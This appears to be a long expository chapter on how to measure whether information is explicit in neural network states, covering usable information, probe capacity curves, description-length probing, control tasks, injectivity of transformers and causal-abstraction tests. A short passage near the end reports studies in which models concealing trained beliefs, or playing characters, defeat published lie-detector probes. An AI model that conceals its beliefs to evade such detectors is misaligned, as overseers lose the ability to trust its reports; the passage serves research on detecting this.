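The two pairs of states always have the same total score, so raising the total for the Spanish states raises the total for the other two by the same amount. Linear readers therefore get the lowest loss by giving every state a probability of one half. That loss is 1 bit, which is no better than guessing without the state, so linear readers extract 0 bits.

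A linear reader can reach 75 per cent accuracy even when it has no usable information. If it answers "Spanish" unless both activations are 0, it classifies three of the four states correctly. But its score for (1, 1) is then higher than its score for either Spanish state, so its most confident "Spanish" answer is the wrong one.

Two hidden units are enough to fix this. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum and passes the result on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on 0. For the exclusive-or code,

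$$z = \max(0,\, s_1 + s_2) - 2\max(0,\, s_1 + s_2 - 1),$$

which gives 1 when exactly one activation is 1, and 0 when both or neither are. With a single hidden unit, the best a reader can do is to single out one state, such as (0, 0), and treat the other three alike. Two of those three are Spanish, so it gives them a probability of two thirds. Its average loss is about 0.69 bits, and it extracts about 0.31.

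The parity code needs a larger reader. No seven activations help recover the content, so a weighted sum of all eight doesn't help either, and a linear reader again recovers nothing. A reader with eight hidden units is enough, because the units can alternately raise and lower the output as the number of ones increases from 0 to 8.

| Readers | Direct code | Exclusive-or code | Parity code |
|---|---|---|---|
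| Linear | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One hidden unit | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | less than 1 bit |
| Two hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit | less than 1 bit |
| Eight hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All functions (mutual information) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

These averages can hide large differences between passages. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version of the measure for single cases, which compares a reader's loss with and without the input. For the one-unit reader just described, the state (0, 0) yields 1 bit, each Spanish state yields about 0.42, and (1, 1) yields about −0.58. The negative value means that the reader does better without the input for passages in that state.

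### Processing can make information usable

Suppose the stream holds the exclusive-or code after layer 10, and the MLP block in layer 11 contains the two hidden units above and writes their output to the stream. Linear readers extract 0 bits after layer 10 and 1 bit after layer 11, although the mutual information is 1 bit throughout. In one exact sense, then, computation makes information explicit by increasing the amount that a stated family of readers can use. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. With unlimited computation, a coded message and its plain text can each be recovered from the other, but the plain text is far more useful to anyone who has to predict something from the message.

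The gain in usable information depends on the family of readers. Layer 11 makes no difference to readers with two hidden units. More processing doesn't always help either, because a block can scramble or overwrite what an earlier block wrote. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) measures usable information layer by layer in language models to judge how reliable an answer is, and notes that this information generally doesn't rise steadily with depth. Evidence about reliability may grow, weaken and partly recover before the model produces its output. So we can't assume that the last layer holds a content in its most explicit form.

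*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare whole representations. It notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a variable, but little usable information, if it encodes the variable in a highly nonlinear way, as the exclusive-or code does. It also uses a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the usable information a state adds for a reader that already has some other variable.

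That version matters for the Spanish passage. A reader without any state starts from a coin flip, but a reader that merely counts the letter ñ already does much better. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each probe score between a floor, which is how well a declared set of simple inputs predicts the target, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

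$R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains. In the main experiment, Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, then probed them for a quantity that determines how the studies should be weighted. When the test data shifted, the largest model's probe $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score was 78 per cent of the way from floor to ceiling before the shift and 82 per cent after it, so most of the drop came from the change in the data rather than from a worse representation.

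Garg also reanalysed four well-known probing studies of language models, comparing their scores with a baseline that uses only the input text. Some of the studies' claims hold, but the text largely explains the results behind others. This usefully corrects how people interpret probe scores, but it only changes what we compare a score with. We still have to choose the readers and measure how hard the content is to recover.

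### The area under a curve

Another approach, as the table of readers above suggests, is to vary the reader's capacity and record how quickly the loss falls. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, turned this into a score for what they call explicitness or ease of use. Capacity is a measure of how complicated a function the reader can compute, such as the reader's number of parameters. The analyst trains the best probe at each of several increasing capacities $\kappa_1, \ldots, \kappa_T$ and plots the test losses $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_T$ against capacity to get a loss-capacity curve.

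The score depends on the area $A$ between this curve and the lowest loss that the state allows, $\ell_{\min}$. If the probe first reaches that loss at capacity $\kappa_{m}$, then

$$A = \sum_{t=2}^{m}\left(\frac{\ell_{t-1}+\ell_t}{2} - \ell_{\min}\right)(\kappa_t - \kappa_{t-1}), \qquad E = 1 - \frac{A}{\frac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_b - \ell^*)}.$$

Here $\ell_b$ is a baseline loss, such as that of guessing, and $\ell^*$ is the lowest possible loss, often 0. The denominator is the area of the triangle under a straight line that falls from $\ell_b$ at the smallest capacity to $\ell^*$ at the largest. A state scores 0 if its curve follows that line and 1 if the smallest probe already reaches the lowest loss for that state. The minimum score is −1.

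Decision trees show how this works for the three codes. A tree tests one activation at a time, and its capacity is its depth, the maximum number of tests it can make. Depth runs from 1 to 8, and the shorter codes are padded with spare bits so that every state has eight activations. The baseline loss is 1 bit and the best is 0, so the denominator is 3.5. With the direct code, one test determines the answer, so $A = 0$ and $E = 1$. With the exclusive-or code, the loss is 1 bit at depth 1 and 0 at depth 2, so $A = 0.5$ and $E \approx 0.86$. With the parity code, the loss stays at 1 bit through depth 7 and drops to 0 at depth 8, so $A = 6.5$ and $E \approx -0.86$.

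These scores depend on the range of capacities and the scale used to measure them. If the trees could be up to 15 questions deep, the exclusive-or code would score 0.93 and the parity code 0.07, even though the states were the same. If we instead measure capacity by the logarithm of the depth, from 1 to 8 again, the scores become about 0.67 and −0.94. The order of the three codes is the same each time. Eastwood and colleagues similarly found that, with real representations, switching between linear and logarithmic scales hardly changed the ranking, except for raw pixels with neural-network probes. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the values, and a cut-off such as "explicit above 0.8" would mean little unless the range and scale were fixed.

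The explicitness score can also be high when the state carries no information about the content. If the state has nothing to do with the language of the passage, no probe of any capacity does better than guessing, so the smallest probe already reaches the lowest loss, $A = 0$, and $E = 1$. Eastwood and colleagues therefore report a separate score for informativeness, based on the lowest loss at any capacity. A state with high explicitness and low informativeness carries little information about the content, but that little is easy to recover. The same framework also scores whether a representation keeps different contents separate. Similarly, *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) proves that those scores can approach their maximum even when the representation leaves out some of the contents entirely.

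Eastwood and colleagues tested the score on about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects, where the contents to recover included the object's colour, shape and size. Some results confirm that explicitness depends on the reader. When they mixed the true values using weighted sums, the mixture scored 1.0 with neural-network probes but 0.72 with random forests, which combine many decision trees. A tree tests one number at a time, so it has trouble separating values that a weighted sum can recover directly.

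The score for raw pixels is harder to accept. With neural-network probes, raw pixels scored 0.82, higher than the 0.71 of a ten-number summary that a network had learned from the same images. With probes built from random features, pixels scored only 0.44, against 0.69 for the summary. A linear probe of a large state has many more weights than one of a small state, but the capacity scale for neural-network probes counts only parameters beyond those of the linear probe. This uncounted capacity probably explains the pixels' higher score with neural-network probes, as well as the rise in scores for autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input) from 0.74 with 5 numbers to 0.93 with 500. The problem affects comparisons between a small model and a large one, but not between two layers of one transformer, whose streams have the same width.

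The score predicted how well simple probes would do on 14 further tasks, with a correlation of 0.96 for linear probes and 0.88 for forests. In each task, the probe had to predict either a weighted sum of the original contents or whether one of them was above its median, so this shows only that ease of use carries over to contents closely related to those already tested.

Later researchers have adopted the score or its basic idea. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies it to the features that interpretability methods find, to see whether simple probes can recover known concepts from them. *LatentVerse* (2026) compares probes of different depths without reducing the curve to one number. In one of its controlled tests, a linear probe recovered the labels perfectly. In another, accuracy was about 11 per cent with a linear probe and 44 per cent with a five-layer one. We don't know where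 that second curve would level off, so giving both accuracies is more informative than giving a score calculated as if the five-layer probe had found everything.

### The length of a message

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the network's states for a set of passages, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as short a message as possible. If the states are no help, each yes-or-no label takes 1 bit. If a probe can predict the labels from the states, Alice can send far fewer bits for the labels, but Bob also needs the probe, so the bits needed to describe it count towards the total.

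They use two ways of counting that cost. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then whatever the probe fails to predict:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(z_i \mid s_i)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that both people agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send.

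In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on a training procedure and start with the same untrained probe. She sends the first labels at full cost, both of them train on those labels, she uses the resulting probe to send the next labels, and so on. With one label at a time,

$$L^{\text{online}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{i-1}(z_i \mid s_i),$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the probe after training on the first $i-1$ labels. A probe that learns quickly gives a short message. In practice, Voita and Titov sent the labels in eleven blocks of increasing size, since it would take too long to retrain the probe after every label.

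The main experiment used ELMo, a 2018 language model. One task was to recover each word's part of speech. The other was a control task, in which every word type had a randomly chosen tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's tag.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, control | Online code, parts of speech | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
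| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The variational code showed the same difference in bits, and its training procedure also removed units that the probe didn't need. Of the 1,000 units in each of the probe's two hidden layers, 33 and 49 remained for the real tags at layer 0, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings at that layer. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy put them in the wrong order in eight settings, while ranking them by the length of the online code was correct in all ten.

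They conclude from the agreement between the codes that success with a small probe and success with little data reflect the same property, which they call the strength of the regularity. This was true of ELMo on the tasks they tried, but it need not hold in general, because the amount of data a probe needs depends on how it learns as well as on how small it could be.

In the parity code, for example, a reader might know only that $z$ is the parity of some subset of the eight activations, and start by treating all 256 subsets as equally likely. Each new label either follows from earlier labels and adds nothing to the online code, or rules out half of the remaining subsets and adds 1 bit. The full code is 8 bits long, the length needed to pick one of 256 subsets. Another reader might memorize the label of each of the 256 activation patterns separately, which takes 256 bits. Eight hidden units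 could compute the answer in either case.

If the first reader is given the direct code with seven spare bits, it again needs 8 bits, because a single activation is also a subset. For this reader, the parity code is therefore just as explicit as the direct one. Linear readers learn the direct code from a few labels, but with the parity code they still need all 1,000 bits for 1,000 passages. The direct code is easier only for readers already biased towards single activations or weighted sums, so whether it counts as more explicit depends on which family of readers we ought to use, which the next section discusses.

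Description-length probes remain in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the variational and online codes as the two standard methods for neural networks. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code, with a control task, to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code for features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it for gender. Both of these report "compression", but they define it in opposite ways. The study of speech sounds divides the length of the uncompressed message by the codelength, so a high value means the content is easy to recover. The study of gender divides the codelength by the uncompressed length, so a high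 value means the content is hard to recover.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the online code into two parts that are worth keeping separate:

$$L^{\text{online}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p_N(z_i \mid s_i) - \log_2 p_i(z_i \mid s_i)\right]}_{\text{cost of learning the probe}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_N(z_i \mid s_i)}_{\text{what the final probe still misses}}$$

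Here $p_i$ is the probe that encodes label $i$ after training only on the earlier labels, and $p_N$ is the final probe. A message can be long because the probe had a lot to learn or because the state leaves the content uncertain, but only the first reason concerns how easily the content can be recovered.

### The number of examples

Whitney and colleagues objected that a codelength depends on how many labels the analyst has. Suppose one state holds a copy of $z$ that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and another holds the parity code. A reader given the error rate needs about 0.47 bits per label with the noisy copy. The reader designed for parities needs 8 bits in total with the parity code. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter message up to about 17 labels, and the parity code gives the shorter one from then on, even though neither state has changed.

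The same reversal appeared with ELMo. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 was the best by description length for recovering parts of speech. With 474,838, layer 1 was the best and layer 0 the worst.

Their solution is to fix the standard of success in advance. The analyst chooses a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task, and then measures what it costs to reach it. If $L(n)$ is the expected loss of a probe after training on $n$ labels, the two measures are

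$$n_\varepsilon = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon).$$

The sample complexity $n_\varepsilon$ is the number of labels the probe needs to reach a chosen loss $\varepsilon$. The surplus description length, $\mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon$, adds up the loss above $\varepsilon$ until the probe reaches that level. For ELMo, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimated sample complexity was 237,967 words for layer 1 and 474,838 for layer 2, while layer 0 didn't reach the target even with all the data. With only 461 words, no layer reached the target, and the method could report that instead of identifying a best layer.

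In the noisy copy example, the copy loses the comparison at a target of 0.1 bits because it never reaches that target. The reader restricted to parities needs fewer than ten labels on average to identify the right subset, while the reader that memorizes patterns needs around 1,570 to see all 256 of them. Sample complexity is easy to understand and matters in practice, since labels are often expensive, but it measures how many labels a reader needs to learn to read a state. A later block of the network has already learned to do this and may recover the parity immediately.

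*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) extends this work from small probes to fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights. Its measure converges to surplus description length as the amount of data grows. In simple theoretical models, a capability the model already has takes few bits to bring out, while a missing one takes many to learn. Capabilities aren't the same as contents, but the reasoning is similar. If a little training produces a large improvement, most of what was needed was probably already there.

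### Short rules that take too long

A short rule can still take far too long to follow. Suppose a network stored $z$ behind a cipher, and the only way to recover it was to try every possible key until one worked. That rule takes few words to state and few examples to learn, so a measure based only on the rule's length would make $z$ look almost as easy to recover as it is in the direct code. Description-length probes avoid this problem in practice because an ordinary probe runs for a fixed and fairly small number of steps, but this leaves the limit on running time unstated.

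Finzi and colleagues state the limit openly. They consider only programs that finish within a time $T$, and look for the one that minimizes its own length plus the loss that remains. For predicting $Z$ from $S$, this is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(Z \mid S)\right]\right\}.$$

They call the length of the best program "epiplexity" and the remaining loss "time-bounded entropy". Here $Z$ and $S$ stand for a whole set of labels and states. They want to find out which training data a model can learn most from, not to rank internal states. In practice, they estimate epiplexity from the loss curves of neural networks. One estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level, which equals the cost of learning when the online code is split as above.

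If the time limit $T$ is too short to try all the keys, the best program for the cipher just guesses. This program and the best program for the direct code are both very short, but guessing leaves a loss of 1 bit per passage, while reading the direct code leaves none. Program length therefore can't measure explicitness unless we also report the remaining loss. If $T$ is long enough for the search to finish, the difference in loss disappears too. The choice of $T$ in effect sets the lower end of Kirsh's scale, where a content is no longer represented even implicitly.

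## Whose ease of use counts: an outside probe or the system itself

Every measure in the previous section depends on both the state and the reader. Linear readers decoded the direct code far more easily than the parity code, but a reader designed for parities decoded both equally easily. What is explicit for a language model depends on how easily its later blocks, which take the state as input, can read it. Analysts rarely measure this directly. Instead, they train a probe and treat its success as a sign of what the later blocks can do.

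In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman defends this substitution with the analogy of a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, then surely I can too, whereas a clever friend might succeed where I would fail. A probe should therefore be much simpler than the network it stands in for. A child's failure, though, shows little about what I can do, so Yetman recommends trying many probes. If at least one carefully chosen probe succeeds, he concludes that the network can exploit the information.

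The analogy leaves out the difference between what a network could learn to read and what it has learned to read. The later blocks of a trained network have fixed weights, which may not respond to a direction in the residual stream even if a probe could read it with a simple sum. So a successful simple probe shows that a network of this kind could use the content, perhaps after more training, but not that this network can use it now.

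### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised control tasks to detect this, such as the random word tags described in the previous section. They too probed ELMo for parts of speech, and drew each word's random tag from the same 45 tags as the real task. They call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control, and measure selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies.

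| Probe of ELMo's layer 1 | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000 hidden units add a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the control. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type was arbitrarily assigned one target that it kept in every sentence: itself, the first word or the last word. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 per cent on the control, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo had learned any grammar.

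Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the words themselves may be easier to identify at layer 1, which helps any probe that memorizes. A layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify, which is a limit of the method. Control tasks also test only the probe, so even a perfectly selective probe could recover something that ELMo never uses.

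### A state that determines the whole prompt

Hewitt and Liang noted that if a state loses nothing about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that standard transformer language models meet this condition with probability 1. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the final state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$, then

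$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta).$$

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the states for two different prompts as a function of the weights. If the model's components are smooth enough (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore give the two prompts different states with probability 1. This remains true after ordinary training, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region that has volume into a set that has none.

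They also looked for collisions in real models by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts, needs the states at every position of one layer. It tries possible first tokens until one gives the observed first state, then does the same for the second token, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. The last token's final state is enough in principle to recover the prompt, but the researchers leave an efficient method for doing so to future work.

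The result holds only for inputs that are actual sequences of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models aren't invertible in the strict sense, since attention, normalization and other components can map different numbers to the same result. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and sets no minimum distance between states, so a difference could be too small for any realistic reader to detect. SIPIT tolerates errors in a state only up to half the distance between the two closest candidates.

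For probing, Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". But the theorem also makes a successful probe less informative. Let $X$ be the prompt, $S$ the state and $Z$ any property of the prompt. Since $S$ determines $X$,

$$I(S;Z) = I(X;Z).$$

This holds for whether the passage is in Spanish, whether it has an odd number of vowels, and anything else we ask about it. It also holds for an untrained network, because the theorem covers random initial weights. We therefore can't infer anything about what the network has learned from the presence of information about the input, since an unlimited probe was certain to find it before training began, but we may learn something from how little a probe needs to find it.

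SIPIT is itself a method for reading a model's internal states, and it shows that information can be present in them but hard to extract. On Llama-3.1-8B, it tried roughly 270 candidate tokens for each position, about 0.2 per cent of the 128,255-token vocabulary, and each trial required running part of the model again. An analyst could identify the language of a passage by recovering the text this way and then reading it. The model's own later blocks get only a single pass and cannot carry out such a search.

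### Truth, or something that goes with it

Limiting the probe doesn't guarantee that it reads the intended content. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes for truth on LLaMA 30b. They followed an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell, which used thousands of true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and general science. Each probe was a small network that received the model's internal state at the end of a statement. Probes trained on the other topics judged scientific statements with about 82 per cent accuracy, which looks like evidence for a general representation of truth.

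Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

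The extra training for the last column included the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. Even then, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature other than truth, one that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

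One feature that would behave like this is whether the things a statement mentions belong together, as the earth, orbiting and the sun do with or without "doesn't". This feature is usually present when an affirmative statement is true and when a negated one is false. A probe that detected only this feature and scored 82 per cent on the affirmative statements would therefore score about 18 per cent on their exact negations. The actual scores were around 40 per cent, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it shows how a probe can do worse than chance on content it seemed to detect well.

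Yetman thinks the concern is legitimate but doesn't undermine probing. Networks rely on shortcuts too, and he sees no difference in principle when a probe does. If every probe fails, he says, we have strong though defeasible evidence that the state carries neither the intended content nor a correlate of it. If a probe succeeds, the state carries information about truth, even if only indirectly. He compares this to the early visual cortex, whose neurons respond directly to patterns on the retina, even though the brain processes their activity as information about objects.

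The injectivity theorem undermines his first reason. Any property that the prompt determines is present in the state, so when all simple probes fail, the property is only hard to extract. His second reason is correct about information but leaves open which content to attribute. The neurons' activity is informative about objects for the brain because of what later areas do with it. To decide which content LLaMA's state has, we would have to know whether later blocks treat it as "this is true" or as "these things belong together". Yetman says that whether a state represents truth depends on how the wider system uses it.

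Later researchers have dealt with the original failure, on negations, better than with the general problem. *Truth is universal* responds to that failure and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests whether probes' outputs stay coherent when a premise before the statement is affirmed or negated, on the grounds that a probe with incoherent outputs hasn't revealed what the model judges to be true.

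von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 responses and tested eight published probes on them. Many failed, especially when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. Perhaps these probes partly read what the character would accept, which for most speakers in ordinary text is close to what is true.

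In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold beliefs that they conceal, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held them. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### The wrong labels for a board

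Probes can also underestimate a network. In the board game Othello, one player has black discs and the other white, and players capture enemy discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own. Yetman reports that Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on sequences of moves. At its best, 99.99 per cent of the moves it predicted were legal. When they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games, the figure was still 99.98 per cent, so it can't simply have memorized games.

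Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Only nonlinear probes succeeded, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and found that a linear probe was enough.

The exclusive-or code from the previous section explains why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move.

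| Black to move, $t$ | Mine, $m$ | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black |
| 1 | 0 | White |
| 0 | 1 | White |
| 0 | 0 | Black |

The disc is black exactly when $m$ (the disc belongs to the player about to move) and $t$ (Black is about to move) match. If a state has one direction for $m$, another for $t$ and nothing else about colour, a linear probe can recover "mine" perfectly, but it gets 0 bits about "black" when the four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are equally common. In positions where Black is about to move, "black" and "mine" are equivalent, so a linear probe can read both. The measured difficulty therefore came from probing for "black", which combines two contents that the network represented separately.

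The network's task helps explain why it uses "mine". The rules for capturing discs are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves needs to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Colour matters only for working out whose discs they are. The content that is easy to read is therefore also the content that the later blocks have a use for.

Nanda and colleagues supported this interpretation with an intervention. They added a vector to the stream at each layer to change one disc from "yours" to "mine" or back, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. They also found that late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it computes the board. By then almost any empty square is a legal move, so the network can predict a legal move without first computing whose discs are where. A linear probe can therefore read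 the board in some positions where the board contributes little to the move. Hazineh and colleagues also concluded that the board is linearly readable.

However, if we may relabel a content until a linear probe succeeds, we can build into the labels the computation that we didn't allow the probe to do. In the parity code, "the first activation is 1" is easy to read, but it has nothing to do with Spanish. "Mine" avoids this objection because we can define it from the rules of the game without looking at the network, and because changing it in the network had the predicted effect on moves.

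### When intervention stops being a test

The Othello result may suggest that intervention can settle questions a probe can't. Many researchers swap parts of a network's internal state between runs to test a whole hypothesis about how it solves a task. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model first identifies a question's language and then uses it to choose punctuation. The analyst runs the model on an English question and a Spanish one, copies the part of the state that supposedly encodes the language from the Spanish run into the English run, and checks whether the model now opens the question with "¿". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the hypothesized algorithm would give. If it is high enough, the analyst concludes that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, roughly a simpler description of what the network does that stays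 correct under intervention.

The analyst has to choose what to copy. An alignment map $\phi$ rewrites the activations in new coordinates, and it must be invertible so that the analyst can copy one coordinate and then translate back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

The map sometimes needs to be nonlinear. In the exclusive-or code, (1, 1) stands for "not Spanish" and (0, 1) for "Spanish". Copying the second activation from the Spanish state into the other changes nothing, since both are 1. But the map $\phi(a, b) = (a, a \oplus b)$ puts the language in the second coordinate. The two states become (1, 0) and (0, 1), copying the second coordinate gives (1, 1), and inverting the map gives (1, 0), which stands for "Spanish".

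Most researchers allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let $\phi$ be any invertible function and prove that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions. The network must solve the task, and its possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. At every layer, different inputs must give different activations, and each possible output must be reachable from some activations. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

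The second and third assumptions show roughly how a map could do this. If every input leaves its own distinct state, the map can recover the exact input and set the chosen coordinate to the value the algorithm assigns to that input. If every output is reachable, the inverse map can turn any swapped combination into a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map itself can therefore carry out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove the second assumption only for untrained transformers, but Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem extends it to trained ones, which makes the problem harder to avoid.

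The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to judge whether the pairs were alike, with the vectors equal in both or unequal in both. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps fell sharply at the third layer for two of the algorithms they tested, as if the relevant variables had become harder to manipulate there. With nonlinear maps the drop disappeared, and for one of these algorithms accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even in networks with random weights. Accuracy for a third algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector, stayed at about 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm.

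They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the two names recur and uses it to pick the other name. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted randomly initialized models of every size perfectly. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, though less well. A model with random weights hasn't learned to follow names, so the map must have supplied the solution.

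The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect swaps at every step, including before training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's success at the task. Maps with one or two layers also reached perfect accuracy as training went on. The trained and untrained models therefore differ in how simple a working map can be, even though some map works for both.

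Testing on new inputs also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the accuracy of the nonlinear map fell to a low level. That suggests it had learned facts about particular names rather than a variable that the model uses. But generalization isn't enough on its own, because the maps in the main experiments worked on new test sentences.

Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss contents that a network encodes in other ways, but if we allow any map, the test becomes trivial. They see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity. A graded notion of explicitness makes this somewhat less troubling because it doesn't require a single correct balance, but it does require us to report the limit we set on the maps. "Layer 20 represents that the passage is in Spanish" is incomplete, just as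 "this fact is easy to read off the numeral" is. A complete claim would name the readers that can recover the content, the maps the analyst allowed for swaps, and the new passages on which both worked.

Content is still a matter of fact, since whether the chosen readers can recover the language of the passage doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The choice of readers needn't be arbitrary either, because the network's design gives us a reason to start with some rather than others.

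### The case for linear readers

Leaving out rescaling, an MLP block with the usual simple units computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{out}} \max(0,\, W_{\text{in}}h + b).$$

Each hidden unit begins by computing the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe, using the weights in one row of $W_{\text{in}}$. So if a linear probe can recover a content, a single unit in the next block could recover it in its first operation. Decoding the exclusive-or code takes two units and a further sum, so other blocks could read the content only after the next block has decoded it. In a transformer, linear readability therefore corresponds to the next block's ability to use the content immediately.

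Attention also begins with linear maps. Yetman quotes Elhage and colleagues, who argue that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's arithmetic operations, and that linear representations are therefore "the natural format" for it. The count of operations is weak support by itself, because the nonlinear steps take few operations, but without them the MLP block above would reduce to a single linear map, which couldn't compute exclusive-or. The results on Pythia are better evidence, since linear maps did better as the model's own ability rose. Sutter and colleagues say that they too are inclined to favour linear representation for this reason, but can't justify this formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even a linear map can do part of the computation itself.

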